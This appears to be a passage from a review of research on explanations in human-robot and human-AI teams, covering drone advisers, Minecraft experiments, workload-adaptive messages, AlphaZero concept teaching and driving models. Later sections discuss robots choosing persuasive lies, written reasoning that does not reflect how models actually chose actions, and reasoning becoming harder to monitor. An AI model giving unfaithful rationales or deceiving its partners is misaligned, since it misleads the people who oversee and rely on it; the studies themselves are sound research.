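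These settings have delayed effects that are hard to predict. If the operator lowers the confidence threshold, the drones will miss fewer people but send more false alerts, which take up time she needs for the real ones. To estimate the effects, the researchers recorded people doing the task and used a simulator to generate about 1,000 variations of their missions. They then trained a program to predict how useful each action would be in the long run. During a mission, the adviser gave the operator up to three actions, ranked by predicted value, and she did not have to follow the calculations behind the ranking.

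The researchers recruited 40 people in two batches. The first batch provided data for training the adviser. Each person in the second batch completed four 20-minute missions, two with the adviser and two without. Half of these people started with the adviser.

| | With the adviser | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 20% more | – |
| Area searched | 26.2% more | – |
| Changes to search settings or area types | 6.75 | 2.25 |
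| Overall workload (NASA-TLX) | 57.5 | 58.9 |
| Mental demand | 58.2 | 60.1 |
| Frustration | 46.8 | 46.0 |

Participants made 6.75 changes with the adviser, 4.25 of which came directly from its advice. They made the other 2.5 or so on their own initiative, roughly as many as without the adviser. The adviser seems to have prompted useful actions that participants would otherwise have neglected, without replacing the ones they already took.

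The increase in area searched is well supported (p = 0.002). The increase in targets found is less certain, because its p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. Workload did not differ significantly. Barr and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that the adviser does not substantially change mental demands, but a study of this size could easily miss a modest change in either direction.

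Operators still had to divide their attention between the adviser and the drones. In a preliminary test, the adviser's messages had their own tab, and participants who felt pressed to answer the drones' alerts often missed those messages. The researchers then put the messages and alerts in one list, in different colors. The list of advice also took a few seconds to update, which may be why participants handled many alerts that were not on it.

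This study involves a real gap in computing power, because the adviser used predictions based on many simulated missions, which no operator could run in her head. The results suggest that operators can benefit from such predictions without understanding them. However, the experiment did not include deliberately bad advice, so it can't show whether participants would have noticed a mistake. Most participants worked in technology or studied computer science, and all had some experience with video games, so other operators might find the task harder.

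The adviser also could not interpret the intelligence messages that the operator received, so it could not use them to change the estimated chance of finding someone in an area. If a message reported hikers near the lake, the operator had to recognize that the adviser's ranking did not reflect this.

### When the software is too fast to supervise

All these experiments gave the operator time to respond. The US National Academies' 2022 report on human-AI teaming considered what happens when software works faster than people can. It defines transparency as providing "a real-time understanding of the actions of the AI system", which is hard to achieve when the system acts faster than a person can follow. The report warns that people who only monitor a highly automated system tend to lose track of the situation and may be unable to step in when needed. It calls for research on how they can keep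 up, or catch up when they have to take over.

Approving every proposal soon becomes impractical as vehicles are added. Suppose each of eight vehicles proposes one change a minute, and the operator needs 10 seconds to judge each proposal. She would need 80 seconds for every minute of the mission. If clearer explanations cut that to 5 seconds per proposal, she could keep up, but she would have only 20 seconds a minute for everything else, and none with 12 vehicles.

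Later research has not removed this limit. In 2026, Mirsky and colleagues argued that a system must decide when to act, ask, wait or hand over control, and that it must allow for slow replies and actions already under way. A drone that asks permission to change course two seconds before a collision, for example, needs a safe default in case nobody answers.

Mirsky and colleagues also recommend letting people constrain the software's choices in advance without specifying every action. The operator could forbid the drones to fly over a hospital, require them to keep enough fuel to return, and ask that only exceptions be sent to her for approval. Chen and colleagues had earlier described a related system, Playbook, in which the operator chooses a prepared maneuver with a short command and the software works out the details. The operator then makes fewer decisions, and can make some of them before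 the mission, when she has time to ask questions.

Rules set in advance cover only what the operator has foreseen. If a rescue helicopter arrives unexpectedly, a drone may follow every rule and still get in its way. The operator would then need to know quickly which of the drones' plans were made on the assumption that no other aircraft would be present.

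## Partners who differ in skill and workload: the Minecraft experiment and its successors

How much explanation a person can use depends on their skill and workload as well as on the robot. Skilled partners may be able to predict the robot's next move without an explanation, while beginners who need one may take longer to read it. Both have less attention for explanations when they are busy.

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested how skill changes the value of an explanation. The experiment used Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials, turn them into tools and parts, and build with them. A participant and a robot character had to build a four-level house of almost 90 pieces as quickly as possible. The robot could gather wood and stone and make some of the parts, but only the person could build. The two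 passed materials through a shared chest. The participant could see the robot's view of the game but could not send it messages.

### A decision tree on the screen

The robot chose its actions with decision trees, which are sets of yes-or-no questions that lead to an action. Each tree asked two questions and had four possible endings. This invented tree has the same size:

```
Does the chest hold fewer than 4 pieces of wood?
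├── Yes: Is the person crafting?
│        ├── Yes: chop birch wood
│        └── No:  chop jungle wood
└── No:  Does the robot have a pickaxe?
         ├── Yes: mine cobblestone
         └── No:  craft a pickaxe
```

The researchers compared three displays. The first gave no explanation, the second showed the robot's current action in a short phrase such as "Mine Cobblestone", and the third showed the whole tree with the current path highlighted.

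The tree is more useful for planning. A player who needs stone can see from the example that she should put more wood in the chest. But she has to look away from the house, find the highlighted path and check the conditions. The robot's choice of action also depended on its guess about what she was doing, which came from a separate tree, so predicting its next move could mean following two trees. It switched to a new action tree in each of the five phases of the build, which made what she had learned from the old one less useful.

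Suppose a player looks at the robot's decision tree 20 times for 3 seconds each, or one minute in total. If this spares a novice one needless 90-second trip for wood, she saves 30 seconds overall. An expert who could have made the trip in 40 seconds loses 20 seconds, and she loses the full minute if she would have guessed without the tree that the robot was bringing wood.

### Watching the robot and working with it

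In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted them to ask about the three levels of situation awareness: what was happening, how the robot made its decisions and what it would do next. The explanations made no significant difference to the answers about what was happening, probably because people could already see both players' views. Both the phrase and the tree improved understanding of the robot's decisions, but the tree improved it more. Only the tree led to significantly better predictions than no explanation.

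Participants in the first experiment only watched and answered questions. For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 30 people aged 18 to 23 who had each played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Participants first built the house alone. They then built it with three robots, which they believed were different but which all ran the same program. The times for building alone fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

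Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with the tree or no explanation, and the tree gave them no significant advantage over no explanation. Experts took significantly longer with an explanation than without one. They were also slower when the display included the robot's guess about the experts' actions than when it showed only how the robot chose its own.

Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already predict much of what the robot would do, so paying attention to the display hindered them more than it helped. The robot was also unusually easy to work with, because the researchers had tuned it with 30 pilot participants to make it cooperative. Experts might have found a decision tree useful if the robot had behaved unexpectedly.

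Novices and experts both rated the robot as a better teammate and more intelligent when it showed the tree, even though the tree made neither group faster. Ratings on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the displays, so the paper's claim that novices suffered from "cognitive overhead" is an inference from their build times rather than a measurement of effort.

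The contrast between novices and experts needs to be replicated with more participants. The researchers divided the participants into these groups after seeing the build times. They report separate tests for each group, but no direct test of whether the effect of explanations differed between the groups. Even the novices were familiar with the game, so the results may not apply to real beginners.

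The experiment involved no real gap in computing power. The researchers wrote the robot's rules by hand, and anyone could work through the two yes-or-no questions. Even so, reading the explanations took time. A decision tree with ten such questions on every path would have 1,024 endings, too many for anyone to read while building a house.

### Training people before they judge explanations

When people are split into groups by speed, the groups may also differ in other ways. Packy (2025) instead used training to create the difference in skill in *The Effect of Explanations from a Robot Teammate on Humans*, a University of Maryland dissertation. In three studies, people assessed computer-generated explanations of varying correctness before and after learning to complete a task with a complex sequence of steps.

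In the first study, participants worked alone, which let Packy check the method. In the other two, they worked with a humanoid robot that could explain its actions. Packy measured their performance, trust and self-rated mental workload, and recorded their brains' electrical activity with electroencephalography (EEG). Packy analyzed theta and alpha waves, two ranges of slow rhythms. Theta activity at the front of the head often increases when people concentrate harder, while alpha activity often decreases. Unlike a questionnaire, EEG can track these changes during the task.

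Packy concludes that people who had learned the task had formed an internal model of the sequence. They performed better, and the model helped them assess the quality of an explanation with less mental effort. People may also find judging explanations easier the second time because they are used to it, so a before-and-after difference need not come entirely from skill at the task.

This result is compatible with the Minecraft experiment, where explanations slowed the experts down. An explanation can be easy for experts to process and still not be worth their time, because it contains little that is new to them. Beginners have the most to learn from an explanation but are the least able to notice when it is wrong.

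### Changing the message with the workload

A person's workload can change in seconds, much faster than their skill, which changes over weeks. Researchers at Delft University of Technology built a robot that adjusts its explanations to an estimate of how busy its partner is. In their eight-minute simulated rescue, the person and the robot clear obstacles and carry victims to a collection point. They score 6 points for each critically injured victim, whom they must carry together, and 3 for each mildly injured one.

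Lei (2022), in *Using Human Workload to Adjust Agent Explanations in Human-agent Teamwork*, describes the estimate. The workload W is the average of a cognitive load C and an affective load A, which stands for emotional strain:

W = 0.5C + 0.5A, with C = 0.2T + 0.8S and A = 0.5D + 0.5P.

All the quantities run from 0 to 1:

- T is the share of the current minute in which the robot has seen the person working.
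- S measures how often she switches tasks.
- D is the severity of what she is doing: 1/3 for walking, 2/3 for removing an obstacle and 1 for handling a victim.
- P is time pressure, which rises steadily during the mission and falls by 0.1 each time the team rescues a critically injured victim.

Suppose T is 0.5, S is 0.4 and P is 0.5. If the person is carrying a victim, C is 0.42, A is 0.75 and W is about 0.59. If she is only walking, W falls to about 0.42. The robot then chooses its message from four levels.

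| Estimated workload | What the message contains |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | Advice, confidence, main reason and what the alternative would lead to |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | Advice, confidence and main reason |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | Advice and confidence |
| Above 0.75 | Advice only |

While she is walking, she might read, "Rescue this victim now. I am 80% confident, mainly because the collection point is close." While she is carrying someone, the message would leave out the reason.

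The researchers showed the simulation to nine people, asked what they would do in various dilemmas and which features mattered most, and built the robot's suggestions and explanations from their answers. The robot's partner could have worked out this advice herself, so the experiment concerns limited attention, not a gap in computing power.

### What the evaluation found

In *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork*, Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2023) compared this robot with two others that adapted to trust or performance, and with one that varied the amount of detail at random. They tested 60 people, 15 with each robot.

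| The robot adapted to | It gave more detail when | Significant differences from random detail |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Estimated workload fell | More trust (3.77 against 3.43 out of 5) |
| Trust | The person rejected more of its advice | More trust |
| Performance | Her score fell behind the predicted score | Lower score (19.2 against 25.0), more satisfaction (4.23 against 3.74 out of 5) |

None of the adaptive robots raised the score. Verhagen and colleagues think the performance-based robot lowered it because it gave the longest messages to the people who were doing worst, which put them further behind. As in the Minecraft experiment, people were more satisfied with explanations that did not help them finish the job.

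Three adaptive robots and five measures allow 15 comparisons, and on average about one would be significant by chance alone. The researchers found four significant differences, but each is based on 30 people.

Lei's thesis describes the workload comparison in more detail, apparently with the same participants. Those whose messages followed their estimated workload ignored 16% of the robot's suggestions, compared with 29% in the random group (p = 0.02). They rated their own workload at 54 out of 100 on average, against 49 in the random group, but the difference was not significant. The robot never gave deliberately bad advice, so following more of its suggestions may have been either an improvement or a sign of overreliance.

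Lei suggests that people may have trusted the adaptive robot more because its messages followed a fixed rule, while the other robot's messages varied for no visible reason. To separate the effects of consistency and adaptation, researchers could give each person in a comparison group the same pattern of message lengths that someone else had received. These messages would be as orderly as the adaptive ones but would not match the reader's workload.

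Everyone in the Delft experiment worked with an advising robot, so the experiment cannot show whether the advice was useful. Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2024) included a group without assistance in *Let people fail!*, which compared ordinary explanations with explanations adapted to the partner. Either a computer or a humanoid robot gave the explanations.

A system can also consider both preference and performance. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) reports a method that shifts the balance between the two as a person progresses through a task. People made fewer mistakes with it than with randomly chosen explanations or explanations chosen only to suit their preferences (p < 0.05). This fits the Delft and Minecraft results, in which the explanations people liked were not the ones that helped them most.

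### When the estimate is wrong

The Delft robot's workload estimates were almost unrelated to people's own ratings, with a correlation of −0.1 in the group of 15 whose messages depended on the estimates. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.4, but even then the estimates would be a poor guide to how busy a particular person felt.

One likely reason is that the robot could observe its partner only when she was nearby. If she spent a minute clearing obstacles in another part of the building, the estimate would include little or none of that work, and the robot might give her its longest message. Time pressure, by contrast, rises for everyone, and if it goes from 0 to 1 over the mission, it adds 0.25 to the estimate. That is enough to move a person up a whole level even if she is coping easily.

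A simple calculation shows how accurate an estimate has to be. Suppose a long message saves a person 6 seconds when she has time to read it and costs her 12 seconds when she is busy, compared with a short one. She is busy half the time, and the robot judges her state correctly with probability a, whether she is busy or free. The robot sends the long message only when it judges her to be free, so its average gain per message is

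0.5 × 6a − 0.5 × 12(1 − a) = 9a − 6 seconds.

Adapting the message is worthwhile only if the robot is right more than two thirds of the time. If it is right only half the time, it loses 1.5 seconds per message, and its partner would be better off with a robot that always keeps its messages short.

Sensors may improve the estimate. *Interpretable Multimodal Framework for Assessing Cognitive Load and Stress* combines brain activity, heart signals and signs of emotion to estimate the load and stress of people who work with robots, and reports an accuracy of 94%. The study did not test whether a system can use such an estimate to choose better explanations.

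Even an accurate estimate of a partner's workload can lead a robot to give the wrong message. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 54 people stack ten blocks with a robot arm under three levels of mental load. Participants could take over before any of the robot's steps, but they gave up the reward for that step. They trusted the robot more when the load was high. Guo and colleagues also cite a study of a missile-defense game in which high load reduced trust, so the effect may depend on the task. Where load does raise trust, a robot that leaves out its reasons when its partner is busy will do so when she is most inclined to go along with it. It would be safer to shorten the wording but still mention anything that could make the advice wrong, such as a faulty sensor.

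Adapting explanations to trust carries a similar risk. The Delft robot inferred trust from how often a person followed its suggestions. Someone who rightly rejected bad advice would appear distrustful and receive more arguments for following it, while someone who accepted every suggestion would receive the fewest reasons to reconsider.

### Letting the person ask

A robot that cannot tell what its partner needs could wait for her to ask. Chiou, Demir and colleagues tested this in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming* (2021), using another Minecraft simulation in which a robot searched a partly collapsed building. A participant outside the building watched the robot's video feed and marked victims and structural changes on a paper map. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, although participants believed it was autonomous.

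The robot sometimes had to depart from the planned route because of a blocked passage or a new opening. The 60 participants, 15 in each group, worked with one of four strategies:

- The robot always explained these changes without being asked.
- It explained only when asked.
- It explained only when asked, and the participant had started the conversation in the practice session before the missions. In the other three groups, the robot had started it.
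- It never explained.

Asking the robot for information takes more effort than receiving it unprompted. Chiou and colleagues count five steps in asking: the person has to work out what she needs to know, put it into a question, send it, watch for the reply and read it. If the robot volunteers the same information, she only has to do the last two. In pilot tests, most people did not ask for information on their own, so the researchers added the group whose members started the practice conversation themselves.

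Starting the practice conversation led people to ask more questions later, but mostly about the robot's location and progress, not its reasons. However, the four groups did not differ significantly in the share of victims they marked correctly (p = 0.73), map accuracy (p = 0.14) or workload (p = 0.42). In pairwise comparisons, people who always received explanations drew more accurate maps than those who had started the practice conversation (p = 0.02), but their maps were not significantly more accurate than those of people who never received explanations.

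Chiou and colleagues nevertheless recommend that the robot offer a moderate amount of explanation without being asked. They rely mainly on a statistical model of which messages went with better results. The model counts a message as an explanation only if it answered a "why" question, so it leaves out the unrequested explanations they recommend. If the model uses plain counts, its curves peak at about one answered question per 20-minute mission. For the robot's other unrequested messages, the performance curve bends the opposite way, which does not fit the advice to send a moderate number. The model also treats each person's two missions as independent.

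The robot also sent more unrequested messages to some groups than to others, and the people who always received explanations had the least experience with Minecraft. Participants could often see the blocked passage in the video before the robot mentioned it. Such an explanation supplies one fact about the building and requires almost no reasoning, which may be why people managed nearly as well without it. If a robot had compared thousands of search routes, its partner would not be able to see its reasons on the screen and would be even less likely to know what to ask.

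## Explaining reasoning that a machine has learned: chess programs and language-driven robots

Most of the robots described so far plan with a list of facts and actions, so they can explain a plan by choosing items from the list. A robot controlled by a trained neural network may have no such list. The network turns camera images into movements using a vast number of numerical weights, and no single weight represents the fact that taking a picture requires a valid calibration. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) write in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* that the reasons for a robot's behavior are inaccessible when its model of the world is a black box. Model reconciliation then has no robot model to copy facts from, and it often lacks a usable human model too, because people can't write down everything they believe about a robot.

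### Learning which facts help

In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) replaced the human model with a program that predicts people's reactions. "Model-free" refers only to the absence of a human model. The robot still has its own model, and the researchers turned parts of it into short messages.

In their example, a warehouse robot carries packages from racks to a chute. It sometimes detours to a station where it recharges its battery and where fragile boxes must be inspected. A new employee finds the detour puzzling, but the robot doesn't know which fact she is missing.

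To find out what helps, the researchers show people some of the messages, let them watch the robot and ask them to mark each step as understandable or not. A program learns from these answers to predict L(s, E), which is 1 if people would find step s understandable after hearing the set of messages E, and 0 if they would not. The robot then chooses the messages that make this total as small as possible:

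C(E) + α × (number of steps predicted to remain puzzling).

C(E) is the cost of giving the messages, and α is the weight on each puzzling step. Suppose each message adds 1 to the score, α is 2 and the detour contains three puzzling steps. Saying nothing scores 6, one message that explains all three steps scores 1, and two messages score 2. The robot gives the single message because that option has the lowest score.

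The researchers first tested this on simulated users, then recruited 45 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to watch a robot with a full battery take a fragile box to the station. The researchers excluded seven people who found nothing puzzling before any explanation. A decision tree trained on the other 38 people's answers scored 0.935 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a program on most of the data and tests it on the rest.

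The tree predicted that people would only need to be told that fragile boxes need inspection at the station. They could work out for themselves that this box must be fragile. A minimally complete explanation would have included both facts, because it doesn't account for people guessing a missing fact from what the robot does.

The score of 0.935 is hard to judge because the paper doesn't report how many steps people found understandable. If they had accepted 90% of the steps, a program that always predicted "understandable" would have scored 0.90. The labels also record acceptance, which is different from understanding. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the method doesn't require the messages to be true, so a robot could use it to choose effective lies.

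The method addresses missing facts. The researchers suggest that a similar program could choose among messages that help with inference, for example by pointing out an action's long-term consequences, but they don't know how a robot could generate them automatically.

### Finding new ideas in AlphaZero

Chess programs are the clearest example of machines that out-compute people. The studies below involve no robot or physical action. But both players know the rules and see the whole board, so a person who can't understand a program's move already has all the facts about the position.

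AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses both to explore possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in the network, although it was trained without human games. Human concepts may only partly match a network's calculations. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 85% accuracy in detecting concepts such as control of the center in the early layers of a different chess network, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper ones.

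In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't. They set aside its raw computing power and studied only its new knowledge and its new ways of using existing knowledge. They therefore aimed to teach patterns that help a person find a good move without repeating AlphaZero's search.

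The researchers started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, rated 75 points apart, preferred different moves. With that gap, the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one. The ideas that decide such positions probably emerged late in training.

For each position, the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the activations along the line of play AlphaZero preferred, z⁺, with those along a worse line it had considered, z⁻. They then looked for a list of weights v such that

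v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here v · z means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Suppose a network has three activations, (2, 5, 1) in the better line and (2, 3, 4) in the worse one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give 5 and 3, so the second activation may represent something the better plan achieves. The method chooses the smallest weights that meet the condition, which leaves most of them at zero. It also requires a minimum difference between the two sides, because otherwise a list of zeros would always qualify. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the method reverses the inequality.

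Each resulting v is a candidate concept. The researchers filtered the candidates in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each v from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

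About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The novelty filter can show that a pattern is unusual in the human games the researchers sampled, but a grandmaster may still know it.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then taught the concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers did not name or describe the concepts, so the examples were the only explanation.

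In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that same square. This seemingly pointless detour weakened the black king, which a few moves later let White give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, White would be losing. A grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

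The table counts an answer as correct if it matches AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, although the first accounts for 5 of the 11 additional correct answers. Results rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too low, because eight rises and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a value of at least 0.32. This would put the average gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still some evidence of improvement. However, this calculation treats the results for the 13 concepts as independent, although they came from only four people.

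The experiment had no control group, so it can't show that the concepts caused the improvement. The players may have learned to look for strange moves or grown used to the puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that elite players already look for unusual ideas. They randomly assigned puzzles to the first and last stages, so the last puzzles weren't deliberately easier, but with so few puzzles they could have been easier by chance.

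Their test with the earlier version of AlphaZero did compare training on a concept's examples with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the concept's examples improved the program more. The same comparison with human players would help show whether their gains on the concept puzzles came from studying the concepts or from general exposure to AlphaZero's style.

The study shows that four of the world's best players agreed with AlphaZero more often after seeing its solutions. People can plausibly learn from a machine that far out-computes them, then, even if they don't follow all its calculations. The study doesn't show that the players won more games or that ordinary players could learn the same ideas. The grandmasters also had plenty of time, so such lessons would suit training before a mission better than explanations during one.

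### Moves that a weaker partner can follow

People who copy a chess program's move often don't know what to do next. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) similarly concludes that the evaluations these programs give often have limited practical value for human players. A machine could instead choose moves that its partner can follow up.

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) tested this with teams that paired a strong chess program with a weak one. In the first game, a coin flip before every move decides which partner plays, and the partners can't consult each other. In the second, called hand and brain, the strong partner chooses a type of piece and the weak one decides how to move it.

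Suppose a brilliant move gives the team a 90% chance of winning if the strong partner plays next, but only 40% if the weak one does. A simpler move gives 80% and 70%. If a coin flip decides who plays next, the team has a 65% chance of winning with the brilliant move and 75% with the simpler one, so the strong partner should choose the simpler move.

The researchers used Leela, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, as the standard strong partner. The weak partner was Maia, which imitates human players, here those at about the 20th percentile on an online chess site. They built three programs to work with Maia:

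- The tree program searches ahead using only Maia's own moves and evaluations.
- The look-ahead program simulates the next two moves and averages over who might play them.
- The retrained program is a version of Leela adjusted on games that Leela and Maia played as a team.

Each played on a team with Maia against a team of Leela and Maia. The score is the share of games won, with draws counting as half a win.

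| Strong partner | Coin-flip game | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Look-ahead | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Retrained | 55.0% | 55.0% | 4.5% to 12.5% |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three programs lost badly to Leela alone but beat it when both had a weak partner. Not every program weaker than Leela can do this, as the last row shows. In the coin-flip game, each of the look-ahead program's moves lowered its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, slightly more than Leela's 1.16. But each of its partner's moves lowered it by only 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner.

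Some of this advantage came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team. A version of the look-ahead program designed only to trick that player scored 62.5%, while one designed only to help its own partner scored 57.0%. The second figure is more relevant to a rescue team, which has no opponent to trick. In hand and brain, the tree program made its own partner play slightly worse than Maia would have played without it.

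The programs also depended on information about their partner's habits. The look-ahead program's median score fell to 53.3% when its partners were models of 23 individual human players, and to 44.0% when its partner was a weak player built on a different type of chess program. If a robot's only information about its partner is that she is a beginner, that may therefore not be enough for it to choose steps she can continue.

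Hamade and colleagues propose a practical definition in which an action is interpretable if a weaker partner can find an effective way to follow it up. This differs from making a plan explicable, which means matching what a person expects. An explicable plan can still leave her with a task she can't finish, and a surprising action can make her next step easy. The definition is limited because a person may continue a plan well without knowing why the robot chose it.

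No people played in these tests. A later study, *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), examined when participants switched roles while playing hand and brain with an AI partner.

### Robots that write out their reasoning

Some robots now produce an explanation as part of choosing an action. They use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that writes out its reasoning in ordinary language before it acts.

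Suppose a laundry robot writes, "This shirt is white, so it goes in the left basket." Its human partner can understand that at once, but the network may have chosen the left basket because most shirts went there in its training data. She could test this by giving the robot a black shirt. If the robot still uses the left basket, the color was not the reason.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves the robot's actions and faithful if it reflects how the robot actually chose them. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful, so better performance doesn't prove that the reasoning shows how the robot decided. It can also be easy to read without being either. Mirsky and colleagues warn that a fluent rationale may make people more likely to accept a recommendation without telling them what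 it was based on.

Researchers can test a robot's written reasoning in several ways.

| Test | What a failure would show |
|---|---|
| Compare the text with the movement | The robot wrote one thing and did another |
| Stop the text early and make the robot act | If the action stays the same, the missing text had little influence |
| Change the text and see whether the action changes | If it doesn't, the action didn't depend on that part |
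| Change the situation that the text mentions | If the action stays the same, the stated reason was probably not the real one |

The first test is the easiest, and a robot could run it during a task. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines a faithfulness gap as a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical result of its actions. But a robot can pass this test by choosing an action first and then writing a reason that fits it.

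*Fast ECoT* (2025) used the second test. The researchers made a robot act after only some of its reasoning steps and measured how far the action differed from the one it chose after the full text. A large difference suggests that the rest of the text mattered. When the robot wrote no reasoning, its action was still notably close to the final one. The paper attributes this to the underlying model having originally learned to act without written reasoning.

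### A test with self-driving cars

Foutter and colleagues studied models that control a car, so their work tests robots but not human-robot teams. Each model describes the scene, gives a reason for a maneuver, names the maneuver and produces a path for the car. The researchers checked five links in this process, including whether the description fits the camera image and whether the path carries out the stated reason.

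The researchers compared several ways of training a model by testing it on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany that it had not seen before. Path error is the average distance between the model's route and an expert driver's. The last column shows how often all five links were consistent.

| Training | Path error | Fully consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating expert drivers | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Added reward for accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% |
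| Added reward for reasoning like an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Added rewards for accurate paths and consistency | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Rewarding accurate paths reduced the error by about a third, but more than half of the model's outputs still contained at least one inconsistency. Adding a reward for consistency raised the share of consistent outputs by 18 percentage points and increased path error by about 4%.

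The last method's results probably look better than they would have with an independent judge, because the same AI system, Gemini, labeled the examples for the program that gave the consistency reward and also graded the final results. Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of the clear cases, depending on the link. The annotators often disagreed with each other. Their average agreement on whether the description fitted the scene was 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A busy supervisor would probably find such mismatches even harder to spot.

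Consistency also can't prove that the text caused the action. As Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, a model could choose a path without using the text and still write a perfectly consistent reason. They therefore also used an image generator to add dangers such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes, then checked whether the text and the path changed appropriately. The published percentages correspond to these counts.

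| Model | Text responded | Path responded | Both responded and matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for accurate paths and consistency | 12 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 5 of 66 |
| Rewarded for accurate paths | 11 of 66 | 16 of 66 | 3 of 66 |
| Rewarded for reasoning like an expert's | 6 of 66 | 14 of 66 | 3 of 66 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, an open-source driving model | 11 of 65 | 10 of 65 | 3 of 65 |

The consistency reward gave the best result, but the reported improvement of 1.6 times over Alpamayo-1.5 amounts to two more scenes. The best model's path responded to the danger in 21 scenes, but even this model's text gave a matching reason in only 5. In one scene with a cyclist, the model rewarded only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down, then sped up. The models had never seen AI-generated images in training, so these counts may underestimate how often they would respond to real dangers.

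Language models raise a similar concern outside robotics: in September 2026, OpenAI stated that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

A robot's intermediate reasoning can take forms other than words. *MolmoAct* (2025) describes a model that estimates the depth of the scene and then plans a path through it before producing movements. If the robot displayed that path on its camera image, its partner could quickly check where the robot was about to go and see whether it followed the path. She would still have to ask why the robot chose that path.
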